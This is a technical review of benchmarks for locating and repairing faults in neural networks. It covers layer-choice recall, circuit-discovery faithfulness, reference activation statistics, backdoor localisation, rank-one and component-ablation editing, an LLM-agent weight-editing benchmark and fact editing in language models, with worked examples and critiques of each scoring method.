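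Yang and colleagues compared their check's results with the best layer to edit in each of 12 networks. Top-1 recall is the share of networks in which the highest-scoring layer was the best one to edit. Top-3 and top-5 recall are the shares in which the best layer was among the three or five highest-scoring layers. The figures in brackets are the success rates of random guessing.

| Architecture | Networks | Layers | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
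|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% (12.5%) | 100% (37.5%) | 100% (62.5%) |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% (6.3%) | 80% (18.8%) | 100% (31.3%) |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% (8.3%) | 100% (25%) | 100% (41.7%) |

The perfect top-5 recall on ResNet-18 is weak evidence that the score indicates where to edit. Picking five of the eight layers at random would include the right one 62.5% of the time, and would do so for all five networks about 10% of the time. The top-1 result of four out of five is much stronger evidence, because random guessing would do at least that well only about once in 900 attempts. The score therefore almost certainly carries some information about where to edit, but how much is unclear, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%. The EfficientNet-B4 result, one out of two, is compatible with almost any accuracy.

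Another weakness of recall is that it depends only on the order of the layers. If editing either of the two best layers gives almost the same result, small differences between runs decide which ranks first, and a method that picks the other is marked wrong even though its choice makes no practical difference. Reporting how much worse the edit was in the chosen layer than in the best layer would avoid this.

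Even perfect recall would not show that the chosen layer caused the error. Take a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, f(x) = w₂w₁x, with sound values w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 1. A fault raises w₁ to 12, so the output for x = 1 is 12 instead of 10. A small change to w₁ moves the output by the same amount, while an equal change to w₂ moves it 12 times as far. G_l therefore selects the second layer, and lowering w₂ to 10/12 restores the correct output for every input. The second layer is the better place to edit by this measure, but the fault is in the first. The score is derived without reference to the weights' earlier values, so it cannot be used to determine which layer contains the fault.

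### Recovering a known circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a different kind of benchmark, which tests methods for finding circuits in language models. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that performs a particular task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, often look for circuits.

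The benchmark covers four tasks. In the first, a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". The other three are arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to Llama-3.1, with eight billion. Looking for a mechanism makes little sense if the model can't do the task, which rules out some combinations of model and task. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the name completions right but only 6% of the colour questions and none of the additions.

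Mueller and colleagues avoid the worst problem with zero ablation by giving each input a fixed partner. For a multiple-choice question, the partner might be the same question with its answers in a different order. They test a component by replacing its output with its output on the partner input. The replacement is therefore a value the component produces on some input, although a mixture of values from two inputs can still be unusual for later layers.

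The first track of the benchmark tests methods that find circuits. A method ranks the connections in the model, and the scorer keeps a fraction k of them and replaces the values passing through the rest. The score of the resulting circuit is its faithfulness,

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the difference between the model's scores for the original input's correct answer and the partner's. "Empty" is the model with everything replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty one and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

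To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and take areas under the curve. They report two such areas:

CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, for k from 0 to 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's, including its errors, so 0 is best. A circuit that leaves out a harmful component may do the task better than the full model, with faithfulness above 1, which raises CPR but makes CMD worse. CMD suits fault-finding better, because a faulty component is one that harms performance on the task.

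By these definitions, both areas give little weight to small circuits, because circuits with up to 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of the range, and those with up to 1% for only a hundredth. A method whose smallest circuits already include the few most important connections may therefore score little better than one that needs a tenth of the network to include them. For a search that should end with one layer or a few filters, faithfulness at the smallest sizes is more useful than either area.

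Neither metric requires knowing the true circuit. To test methods against a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the name task with a circuit they had specified in advance. They scored methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. Even when AUROC is high, many connections outside the circuit can rank above the true ones. If 10 of 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a true connection ranks below about 50 false ones on average. Precision among the top few connections would show this.

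The second track concerns what a component's output represents. When a model adds 12 and 9, it may store the 1 carried from the ones column. A method has to find where the model stores this variable and which part of the hidden vector (the list of numbers passed between layers) holds it. The scorer then replaces the variable's value with the one from another sum, such as 12 + 5, where nothing is carried. If the method has found the variable, the model's answer should change from 21 to 11.

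The best methods on the first track either attribute the output to connections or learn by optimisation which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search did best on the second track. It uses labelled examples to learn directions in the hidden vector that match the variable. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a hidden vector as a small number of active features chosen from a large set, did no better than the vector's original entries. Mueller and colleagues take these clear differences as evidence of real progress in the field.

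These results are only indirect evidence about fault-finding, because the circuits perform tasks that the models mostly do correctly. A circuit contains every component the task needs, and nearly all of them could be working properly, so when the model makes a mistake, a correct circuit narrows the search but doesn't identify the faulty component. The trained model with a known circuit would be a good starting point for a stronger test. An experimenter could damage one connection inside the circuit and, separately, one outside it, and check whether a method finds the damaged connection each time.

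### Comparing activations with a stored reference

The means and variances stored in a ResNet-50's normalisation layers, one of each per channel (the output of one filter), are a record of normal behaviour. In the deployment faults that Li and colleagues planted, their language-model agent used these numbers to find where a network's behaviour first departed from normal. Its simplest measure compares variances. If v is the stored variance of a channel c in layer l, and v̂ is the variance measured on the new images, the layer's deviation is

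d_l = median over c of |log(v̂ / v)|

Because of the logarithm, halving and doubling a variance both give 0.69. Suppose a layer has three channels with stored variances of 4, 1 and 9, and their variances on the new images are 2, 1.1 and 18. The channels' values are 0.69, 0.10 and 0.69, so the layer's deviation is 0.69.

The rule then selects the first layer whose deviation lies outside the range of the layers before it. Order matters because a fault also disturbs the layers after it. If the deviations of six layers are 0.05, 0.04, 0.07, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.70, the fifth layer has the largest deviation, but the problem starts at the fourth. A method that selects the layer with the largest deviation would often select a working layer that receives bad input.

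The formula can miss faults or point to the wrong component. Reversing the sign of a layer's weights does not change any variance, but the agent still found this fault because the measured means were the negatives of the stored ones. The median also changes little when only a minority of channels are damaged, so random noise in eight of a layer's 256 filters would hardly change that layer's own deviation. Faults after the last normalisation layer, such as swapped class labels, do not affect the statistics. If the first layer deviates, the cause may be the images rather than the weights, as with the image loader that swapped the tomato classifier's colours.

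The transformer ViT-B/16 stores no such statistics, so Li and colleagues used it to test how much a reference helps. The agent had already declared four of 12 faulty transformers free of faults. The researchers gave it the same 12 models again, along with three sound ones, both with and without a reference. The reference consisted of activation statistics for each module, measured on the fault-free model with different images. Without it, the agent again missed four faults and repaired four models. With it, the agent missed none and repaired eight, and the median number of model runs fell from 11 to 6. The agent edited none of the sound models in either condition.

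If the reference made no difference, all four misses would fall on the same side about 9% of the time, so the comparison alone isn't conclusive. But the first attempt on these models also produced four misses, and all 12 misses in the study happened where the agent had no usable reference, nine on transformers and three on the object detector. The detector's stored statistics don't match its own activations, and recalculating them on new images lowers its score from 0.38 to about 0.12 even when nothing is wrong. Li and colleagues didn't test whether this mismatch caused the detector's misses by supplying a correct reference, as they had done for the transformer.

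Noticing a fault is easier than locating it. Li and colleagues also wrote a simple detection program that used the same reference for the transformers. It flagged all 12 faulty models and one of the three sound ones. On the six models with a single fault, it located the fault correctly in four. Each fault's location was known, so this result does measure localisation, but with only six cases the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 90%. In one model with two faults, the reference also failed to expose the smaller one, a flipped kernel in the layer that first processes the image, and no run in either condition found it.

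A network can contain other clues when the stored statistics are useless. In one set of three segmentation models, Li and colleagues flipped the kernels of six layers and then recalculated all the statistics, so that the stored and measured values agreed everywhere. They expected the agent to repair at most one of the models, but it repaired all three. It noticed that the typical spatial pattern of the kernels in one stage was the reverse of that in the other stages. Each repair took 47 or 48 of the 50 permitted model runs, because the agent also had to re-estimate all the statistics after flipping the kernels back.

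### Comparing the faulty network with a clean copy

A complete, fault-free copy of the network is an even stronger reference. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find backdoors. Its method, SHARPEN, runs an image with the trigger through both the infected network and the network as it was before the attack, then compares the attributions.

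The attributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the unit joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join. Calculating this exactly is far too slow for a large network, so SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, which approximates the values in a single backward pass. If S(faulty) and S(clean) are a unit's values in the two networks, the score of a layer with M units is

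(1/M) × Σ |S(faulty) − S(clean)|

SHARPEN ranks the layers by this score, then ranks the units within the top layers by their individual differences. In a convolutional layer, each position of a filter's output counts as a unit, and the method traces a suspicious unit back to its filter.

In a case study on VGG16, an image classifier, the two layers nearest the output had the highest scores. Sun and colleagues conclude that the backdoor affected these layers most, and they chose them for repair along with two layers from the last convolutional block. But the ranking may simply reflect how many units each layer has. Shapley values in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and its average output on a set of background images. The differences between the two networks therefore have the same total D in every layer, and a layer's score can't be lower than |D|/M,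 where M is the number of units in the layer. In a standard VGG16, a fully connected layer has 4,096 units, the first layer of the last convolutional block has 100,352 and the very first layer has about 3.2 million. The minimum score is about 25 times higher in the fully connected layer than in the last block, wherever the fault is. An early fault also changes the activations of all later layers, and SHARPEN, unlike the rule that Li and colleagues describe, doesn't look for the first layer that deviates.

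Sun and colleagues tested the search by using the same optimiser to repair three sets of neurons: those with the highest scores, the same number chosen at random, and those with the lowest scores.

| Problem | Highest scores | Random | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in VGG13: cut in attack success | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial images on VGG13: cut in attack success | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
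| Racial bias in an income classifier: cut in unfairness | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

Adversarial images contain small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. The large differences between the results for selected and random neurons leave little doubt that the scores identify neurons whose weights are worth changing. Sun and colleagues also describe the experiment as evidence of accurate fault localisation, but there is no list of faulty neurons to compare with SHARPEN's choices. They planted the backdoors by training already trained networks for ten more rounds on data that included images with the trigger, so any weight could have changed, as in the TrojAI networks. The comparison would also be more informative if the random neurons came from the same layers as the selected ones. Otherwise, part of the advantage could come from editing late layers rather than from picking particular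 neurons within them.

With the clean copy, the experimenter could run the two restoration tests described earlier, restoring each layer on its own and then every layer except that one, and compare SHARPEN's ranking with the results.

In practice, a developer who still has the clean network can usually use it instead of repairing the faulty one. Li and colleagues advise first comparing a broken model with the original, if available, because this locates most conversion errors directly. They withheld the original from their agent for this reason. A localisation score therefore means little unless the benchmark states whether each method received a clean network, activation statistics, pairs of clean and corrupted images, or only the faulty weights. Benchmarks should rank methods separately if they received different references.

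## Scoring the repair and its side effects

A repair score needs three parts. The first is the share of the targeted errors that the edit corrects. The second is the share of errors it corrects on new inputs that trigger the same fault, since an edit may work only on the images used to make it. The third is the amount of correct behaviour that the edit breaks.

The last-layer edit to the tomato classifier does badly on the third part because it made the network misclassify photograph B, which the faulty network had classified correctly. Recovery, the share of a lost score that an edit restores, works as a single measure when a fault affects most inputs. But many natural errors affect only a few inputs, so correcting them barely changes accuracy on the whole test set. For these errors, each part needs its own score.

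### Changing one association in a layer

Rank-one editing, the method Yang and colleagues use for their repairs, has a formula designed to limit side effects. It treats a layer as a store of keys k and their values v = Wk, where W is the layer's weight matrix. To correct the value of a key k* to v*, the change in the weights, D, must satisfy Dk* = v* − Wk*. This edit also changes the value of every other key kᵢ by Dkᵢ. The best edit meets the condition for k* and minimizes Σ‖Dkᵢ‖², the total squared change in the values of the layer's ordinary keys.

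Lagrange's method for minimising under a constraint gives DC = Λk*ᵀ, where C = Σkᵢkᵢᵀ and Λ is a vector still to be found. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives D = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, and the condition on k* then determines Λ:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The change has rank one because every row is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k*. C records which directions the ordinary keys use. Its inverse shrinks the update along the directions they use most and shifts it towards those they seldom use, which protects the existing pairs.

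For example, a layer with two features, road and snow, might pass both on unchanged, so W is the identity matrix. A snowy road gives the key k* = (1, 1), which later layers process incorrectly. The edit should map this key to the value of an ordinary road, (1, 0). If the layer's ordinary keys are nine plain roads, (1, 0), and one patch of plain snow, (0, 1), then C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, C⁻¹k* = (1/9, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 10/9. The required change in the value is (0, −1), so Λ = (0, −0.9). The edit leaves the first row of W unchanged and changes the second from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 0.1).

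The table compares this edit with two others. The first ignores C, and the second is for a layer that normally receives nine patches of snow and one of road.

| Key | Value before | Edit without C | Edit with C, roads common | Edit with C, snow common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy road (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Plain road (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.1) | (1, −0.9) |
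| Plain snow (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.9) |

All three edits fix the snowy road. With roads common, C lowers the total squared movement from 2.5 to 0.9, but the layer loses nine tenths of its response to plain snow, the rare key. That loss would barely show on a test set with the same mix of images. The side-effect score therefore needs a second set of inputs that resemble the target of the edit but should keep their old outputs.

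C also protects only the stored keys, so an edit can still change the outputs for inputs whose keys were not stored. Yang and colleagues argue that C can't fully separate k* from the stored keys when k* lies outside their span, meaning that no weighted sum of them equals k*. This is one of their reasons for preferring rank-one edits on networks whose training data included the corrupted images. In principle, though, the stored values are easy to preserve in this case, because an update along the part of k* orthogonal to every stored key leaves them all unchanged. C then has no inverse, so a program has to find that direction in another way.

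### Rewriting a classifier's rule

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, extended rank-one editing from image generators to classifiers. Their edit starts from an exemplar, a pair of images that differ in one concept. In the first test, the pair is an image of a police van on a road and a copy with the road replaced by snow texture. The snowy image supplies the keys and the original supplies the values, so the edit needs no class labels. Real layers contain a ReLU and receive the concept at many positions in the image, so Santurkar and colleagues find Λ by gradient descent instead of using the formula above.

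They made this edit to a VGG16 trained on ImageNet and tested it on real photographs of seven other classes in snow, such as fire trucks and school buses. Each class had about 20 photographs, except traffic lights, which had nine. The edit lowered the error rate in several classes, while fine-tuning on the same pair did not help. This is a demanding test of the second part of the score because neither the classes nor the snow came from the exemplar. To check for damage, Santurkar and colleagues also tested the edited model on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, including ski scenes. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer images classified correctly.

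The second test concerns typographic attacks, in which a written word misleads the classifier. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels a teapot "iPod" if someone sticks a note with that word on it. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects with and without such a note, then edited the model so that the written word gave the same value as a blank patch. Editing with a single exemplar corrected all the errors. Fine-tuning the chosen layer and all later ones corrected most of them, but the model then labelled other images "teapot", the class of the training image, and did markedly worse on ordinary pictures of iPods. The two methods would have looked similar if tested only on the attacked photographs. However, six objects are too few to measure a success rate, and in one version of the test the exemplar was one of the six.

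For a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues altered existing datasets automatically. One program found a concept such as "wheel" in each image, and another redrew it in a new style such as "wooden". They kept a concept only if it affected at least three classes, appeared in at least 20% of each class's test images and lowered accuracy on those images by at least 15% when redrawn. They also removed cases where the concept was the object being classified, since it is unreasonable to expect a network to tell a poodle from a terrier once both have been redrawn.

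The exemplars for each edit come from a single class. Of the remaining altered images, 30% serve to choose settings and 70% to test. The main score counts only images that the network classified correctly before the alteration:

errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after it) / errors before the edit

Suppose a network classifies 200 photographs correctly but fails on 40 of them when the wheels are made wooden. An edit that reduces the errors to 25 scores 37.5%, and one that increases them to 50 scores −25%. New errors among the other 160 photographs count against the edit.

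Santurkar and colleagues calculated this score separately for the exemplars' class and the other classes, and separately for the wooden texture used in the edit and textures it had not used. Both editing and fine-tuning corrected errors in the exemplars' class. In the other classes, editing with three exemplars often cut errors by more than 20 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it fixed. Averaging over all classes would have made this difference harder to see.

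Their control on damage is weaker. They rejected any setting that lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by more than 0.25 points. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, 50 from each class, so this limit allows a net loss of 125 correct predictions. An edit could make the model misclassify every image in two classes and still pass. They also calculated C from the test images, so the edit protects the same images that are used to measure its side effects. C uses no labels, so the resulting bias may be small, but calculating C from a separate set of images would remove it.

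### Repair by switching components off

COAR-EDIT, the editing method that Shah and colleagues built on their attribution scores, removes errors by setting the weights of a few components to zero rather than computing new ones. The experimenter supplies target examples, on which the output should change, and reference examples, on which it should not. An edit is effective if the margin changes by at least δ on average over the targets and by at most ε over the references. This definition depends on the size of the change but not its direction, so an edit that made every target error worse could satisfy it, a flaw that the reported accuracies don't share.

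To choose components, COAR-EDIT compares each one's attribution scores on the two sets using a t-statistic:

τ = (mean on targets − mean on references) / √(variance on targets / number of targets + variance on references / number of references)

If a filter's scores average −0.3 on 20 targets and 0.1 on 20 references, with a variance of 0.04 in both sets, then τ = −0.4 / √0.004, or about −6.3. A negative score means that switching off the filter raises the margin, so COAR-EDIT raises the margins on the targets by switching off the components with the most negative τ.

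Shah and colleagues tried the method on five tasks: correcting single errors, improving performance on the group of images the model handles worst, resisting typographic attacks, forgetting a class and localising a backdoor. The first three differ in how much of a repair they test.

To correct single errors, researchers edited a ResNet-50 separately for each ImageNet validation image that it misclassified. In one case, switching off three of its 22,720 filters changed the answer from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". They could correct every error this way, but the median edit lowered validation accuracy from 75.36% to 75.18%, a net loss of about 90 correct classifications among the 50,000 images. Because each edit targets a single image, the task also doesn't test whether the edit corrects the same mistake in other images.

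The group task does test that. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and networks learn to rely on the background. Shah and colleagues chose 210 filters using 20 examples from each group. Switching them off raised test accuracy on the worst group from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. On CelebA, which consists of celebrity portraits, switching off 26 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 47% to 85% and the average over groups from 84% to 90%. Accuracy over all portraits fell by five points from 96%, because the groups that gained contain few of the images. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the classifier will be used, so reports of repairs should give both averages.

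The repair for typographic attacks edited a CLIP model using 15 pairs of images, each pair showing the same image with and without words added by computer. Switching off 300 components (0.4% of the total) raised accuracy on new images with computer-added words from 51% to 89%. Accuracy rose from 54% to 86% on real photographs of objects with words attached, and did not fall on images without attacks. Of the three tasks, this one gives the best evidence that an edit removed a general weakness, because the edit used only computer-added words but also worked on words attached to real objects.

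### Three requests for an editing agent

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) scores the repair in a similar way but has a language model make the edit. The language model works as an agent, calling tools that run an image classifier, read some of its weights and change them. It receives the classifier's responses to images but not the images themselves. It can't use gradients or train the classifier, and each request allows 20 test runs, 30 weight readings and 8 edits.

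The benchmark contains three kinds of request:

- Relabel a concept: move one bird species in Waterbirds, or one of the 100 fine classes in CIFAR-100, to a different output class.
- Fix a confusion: stop the classifier from labelling images of one class as another, in CIFAR-100 or in Entity-30, a version of ImageNet with 30 broad classes.
- Fix a subgroup: correct the classifier's errors on sketches of one class in PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

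Only the second and third requests are repairs. In the first, the classifier was already correct by its original labels, so the request tests how precisely an agent can change behaviour on demand. For each request, the agent receives five or eight support images with the labels the classifier should give them, and 64 reference images with their current labels, which should not change.

Ropinski and Kranz calculate all scores on images withheld from the agent. For relabelling, success is the share of the concept's test images that receive the new label, and the side effect is the share of all other test images whose label changes. For the two kinds of repair, success is the share of the targeted test errors that the edit corrects, and the side effect is the share of previously correct images outside the target group that the classifier gets wrong after the edit. The net score is success minus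 side effect, so an unedited classifier scores 0.

They also tested whether training can make a classifier easier to edit. Label smoothing trains towards less extreme outputs. Two other methods apply trial edits during training. Editable Neural Networks (ENN) uses steps of gradient descent as the edits, while their own Edit-Ready Training (ERT) uses rank-one edits to the final layer, where the agents made nearly all their changes. To move a concept from class y to class t, ERT finds a direction d that separates the features of the concept's images from those of other images, adds βd to the weights of class t and subtracts βd from those of class y. It then adjusts the whole network so that the edit moves new images of the concept to class t without affecting other images. It keeps these adjustments but discards the edit.

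The two main agents were GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. Their average net scores over nine combinations of dataset, request and architecture were:

| Training of the classifier | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| ENN | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ERT | 0.74 | 0.72 |

ERT's lead over standard training is well beyond chance on these nine combinations, but its lead over ENN could be due to chance. Most of the gain comes from classifiers that were hard to edit. On the Entity-30 confusions, for example, ERT raised Astra's net score from 0.46 to 0.79, while on PACS it made almost no difference. Two weaker agents, GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, averaged 0.45 and 0.30. Gemma changed no weights in more than half of its attempts.

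The separate figures show a side effect that the net score does not. The next table gives these figures for Opus, with standard training first and ERT second.

| Request and classifier | Success | Side effect | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel, Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 0.51 / 0.73 | 0.101 / 0.107 | −5.1 / −6.3 |
| Relabel, Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 0.39 / 0.85 | 0.059 / 0.085 | −3.8 / −6.5 |
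| Relabel, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.035 / 0.046 | −2.8 / −4.0 |
| Relabel, CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.029 / 0.020 | −3.0 / −2.4 |
| Confusion, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.014 / 0.024 | −0.8 / −1.5 |
| Confusion, CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 0.004 / 0.005 | −0.2 / −0.2 |
| Confusion, Entity-30, ResNet-50 | 0.45 / 0.77 | 0.014 / 0.032 | −1.0 / −2.4 |
| Subgroup, PACS, ResNet-18 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.057 / 0.088 | −3.4 / −5.4 |
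| Subgroup, PACS, ViT-B/16 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.070 / 0.110 | −4.1 / −6.6 |

Relabelling unavoidably lowers accuracy somewhat, because a relabelled image counts as an error against its original label. The last five rows are repairs, though, and accuracy fell in all five, which means the edits created more errors than they removed. Over the nine rows, the average loss was 2.7 points with standard training and 3.9 with ERT, so ERT's higher net score came with more damage overall.

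The two measures disagree because the net score gives a small group of errors the same weight as all the images the classifier already gets right. Suppose a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right, and the request targets 100 of its errors. An edit that corrects 90 of these but causes errors on 450 of the 9,000 has a success of 0.90, a side effect of 0.05 and a net score of 0.85, yet the total number of errors rises by 360. A developer might accept that if the 100 errors were dangerous. Because this depends on how the classifier is used, the benchmark should report the number of errors corrected and the number caused next to the net score.

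A small side effect can also fall entirely on one class. An edit that stops a model from mistaking class A for class B makes A more likely relative to B, so true images of B are most at risk of being misclassified. With 30 classes of equal size, an edit that made the model misclassify every image of one class would give a side effect of about 0.034. The 0.032 in the Entity-30 row could mean light damage to many classes or the misclassification of nearly every image in one, and only per-class scores would distinguish the two.

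Ropinski and Kranz also scored the network after every edit call. The first call achieved most of the final net score but lowered accuracy by about 10 points for Opus, and later calls recovered much of that loss. An agent that stopped as soon as the support images had the right labels would leave much more damage, which is a good reason to give any repair method reference images as well as errors.

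### Facts in language models

Benchmarks for editing facts in language models divide the score similarly. In a typical case from CounterFact, the original model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit should change the answer for this French actress to "English". Efficacy measures whether the edited model gives the new answer to that prompt. The paraphrase score repeats the test with different wording, which corresponds to new inputs with the same fault. Locality measures whether other facts stay unchanged. In CounterFact, the locality prompts are about similar subjects that share the old answer, such as other people whose mother tongue is French. The other common benchmark, zsRE, consists of questions and answers and tests locality with unrelated questions.

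The usual efficacy score in CounterFact is lenient. It counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. An edit that changes "French" to "English" therefore passes if the model gives "English" a probability of 3% and "French" 2%, even if the model would write something else. For zsRE, which records no old answer, the scorer compares the model's output with the new answer.

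None of these scores tests whether the edited model withholds the new answer where it would be wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this by adding a negation to the prompt. After the edit, the model should no longer complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The test resembles the check on ordinary pictures of iPods after the typographic edit, because the prompt contains what the edit responds to but calls for a different output.

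The way these edits work gives reason to expect failures. The methods in this study adjust a layer's weights so that a key produces a new value, much as in rank-one editing. They take the key from the last word of the subject, here "Darrieux". Because the models process text from left to right, the features at "Darrieux" are the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edited layer therefore produces the same new value in both cases, and only later computation can account for the "not".

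Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods on two models, using 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, made in batches of 100. They required the output to match the inserted answer exactly, which is stricter than comparing probabilities. They also ran a reversed test, in which they edited with the negated sentence ("... is not English") and then asked the plain question. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the inserted answer, as a range across the nine methods.

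| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt | Negated edit, negated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 76–86% | 96–98% |
| zsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 82–92% | 94–96% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 67–82% | 77–96% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 34–56% | 59–74% |

The inserted answer should be rare in the two middle columns. It is common on three of the datasets, which supports Liu and colleagues' claim that the edits tie a name to an answer largely regardless of the words between them. Their statement that every method collapses on all four datasets is too strong, because on Wiki-CounterFact the edited models gave the inserted answer to negated prompts in at most 8% of cases. Negated edits still led to wrong answers there in a third to a half of cases.

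The results also lack a comparison with the unedited model. Darrieux's mother tongue was French, so an unedited model could correctly complete the negated sentence with "English", and some of the 67–77% may predate the edit. Language models may also handle negation badly for facts they learned in ordinary training. Giving the unedited model the same negated prompts would settle both points. If it completes "is not" with "French" about as often as the edited model completes it with "English", the model handles negation no worse for the edited fact than for other facts.

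A second test in the same study doesn't have this gap. Liu and colleagues turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. They left out cases in which the model had not answered true or false before the edit, or had answered "true" both before and after it. On Multi-CounterFact, Llama-3-8B gave the inserted answer 96–98% of the time but called the matching statement true in only 46–77% of the remaining cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 65–94% and 27–37%. The exclusions make the results look somewhat worse than they are, because they remove statements the model called true both before and after the edit but keep those it called true before and false afterwards. Even so, the difference between the two measures is too consistent to dismiss, and it means that an edit can change what a model writes after one prompt without changing its answers to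 closely related questions.

Ordinary use is a harder test still, because the model has to write the whole answer itself. Many benchmarks make this easier by supplying the first words of the correct answer and checking only the next one. If the answer is "British Broadcasting Corporation", the benchmark supplies "British Broadcasting" and checks for "Corporation". Some also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would have added isn't scored. Liu and colleagues cite another 2025 study, *The Mirage of Model Editing*, which removed both aids and found that some but not all editing methods then did much worse. A benchmark for repairs to language models should therefore let the model finish its reply and score all of it.

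## Measuring whether finding the place improves the repair

A successful repair does not support the claim that locating the faulty component helped, because editing another component might have worked just as well. Testing that claim requires editing each component under equal conditions and scoring every repair.

Let s(i, j) be the score after editing component j of faulty network i, and let L(i) be the component that the method locates in that network. The gain from localisation is

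gain = averageᵢ s(i, L(i)) − maxⱼ averageᵢ s(i, j)

The gain from locating the faulty component is the method's average score minus that of the best fixed rule. A fixed rule edits the same component in every network, such as the last layer, so it needs no search. Even a perfect search can beat the best fixed rule only if the best component to edit differs between networks.

Best-layer search edits every layer in turn and keeps the one that scores best on held-out data. Lee and colleagues call it cross-validation and use it as the reference for methods that choose a layer with less computation. No method that chooses one layer can beat it except by luck, so its lead over the best fixed rule is the most that any such method can gain on a given test. It needs a separate repair for each candidate, which is practical for four blocks but not for the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50. A method that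 only matches best-layer search can therefore be useful if it needs much less computation. When several layers score about equally, the choice between them depends partly on luck, so the chosen layer's final score should come from fresh images.

### Noise in one block at a time

An experiment by Lee and colleagues provides all the numbers needed for this calculation. They added noise to one part of a CIFAR-10 classifier and then tuned each part in turn. The network, a ResNet-26, has three blocks of layers and a final classification layer. The tuning images came from CIFAR-10's test set, which the network had not trained on. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent. The right-hand column, calculated from the others, weights the four fault sites equally.

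| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 | 46.20 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 | 67.25 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 72.95 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 | 55.58 |
| Whole network | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 90.75 |

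A perfect locator always tunes the noisy part and averages 92.25%. The best fixed rule, "always tune the third block", averages 72.95%, so the gain from localisation is 19.3 points. "Always tune the last layer" averages only 55.6%, so comparing the locator with that rule alone would show an advantage of 36.7 points, nearly twice the true gain.

If the experimenter had planted noise only in the third block and the last layer, always choosing the third block would give an average accuracy of 92.05%, and the perfect locator would give 91.95%. This difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the individual accuracies, which is about half a percentage point for the last-layer faults, so the test could not distinguish the perfect locator from a rule that always chooses the third block.

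However, tuning the third block repairs noise in the last layer (92.0%), but tuning the last layer does not repair noise in the third block (62.0%), so the two late sites are not interchangeable. This is probably because the third block has many weights and can learn to produce features that suit the noisy last layer, whereas the last layer, as in the tomato classifier, can only use the features it receives. A localisation score that counts only right and wrong answers would treat the two possible mistakes alike, even though blaming the last layer for noise in the third block loses 30 points here and the reverse mistake loses nothing.

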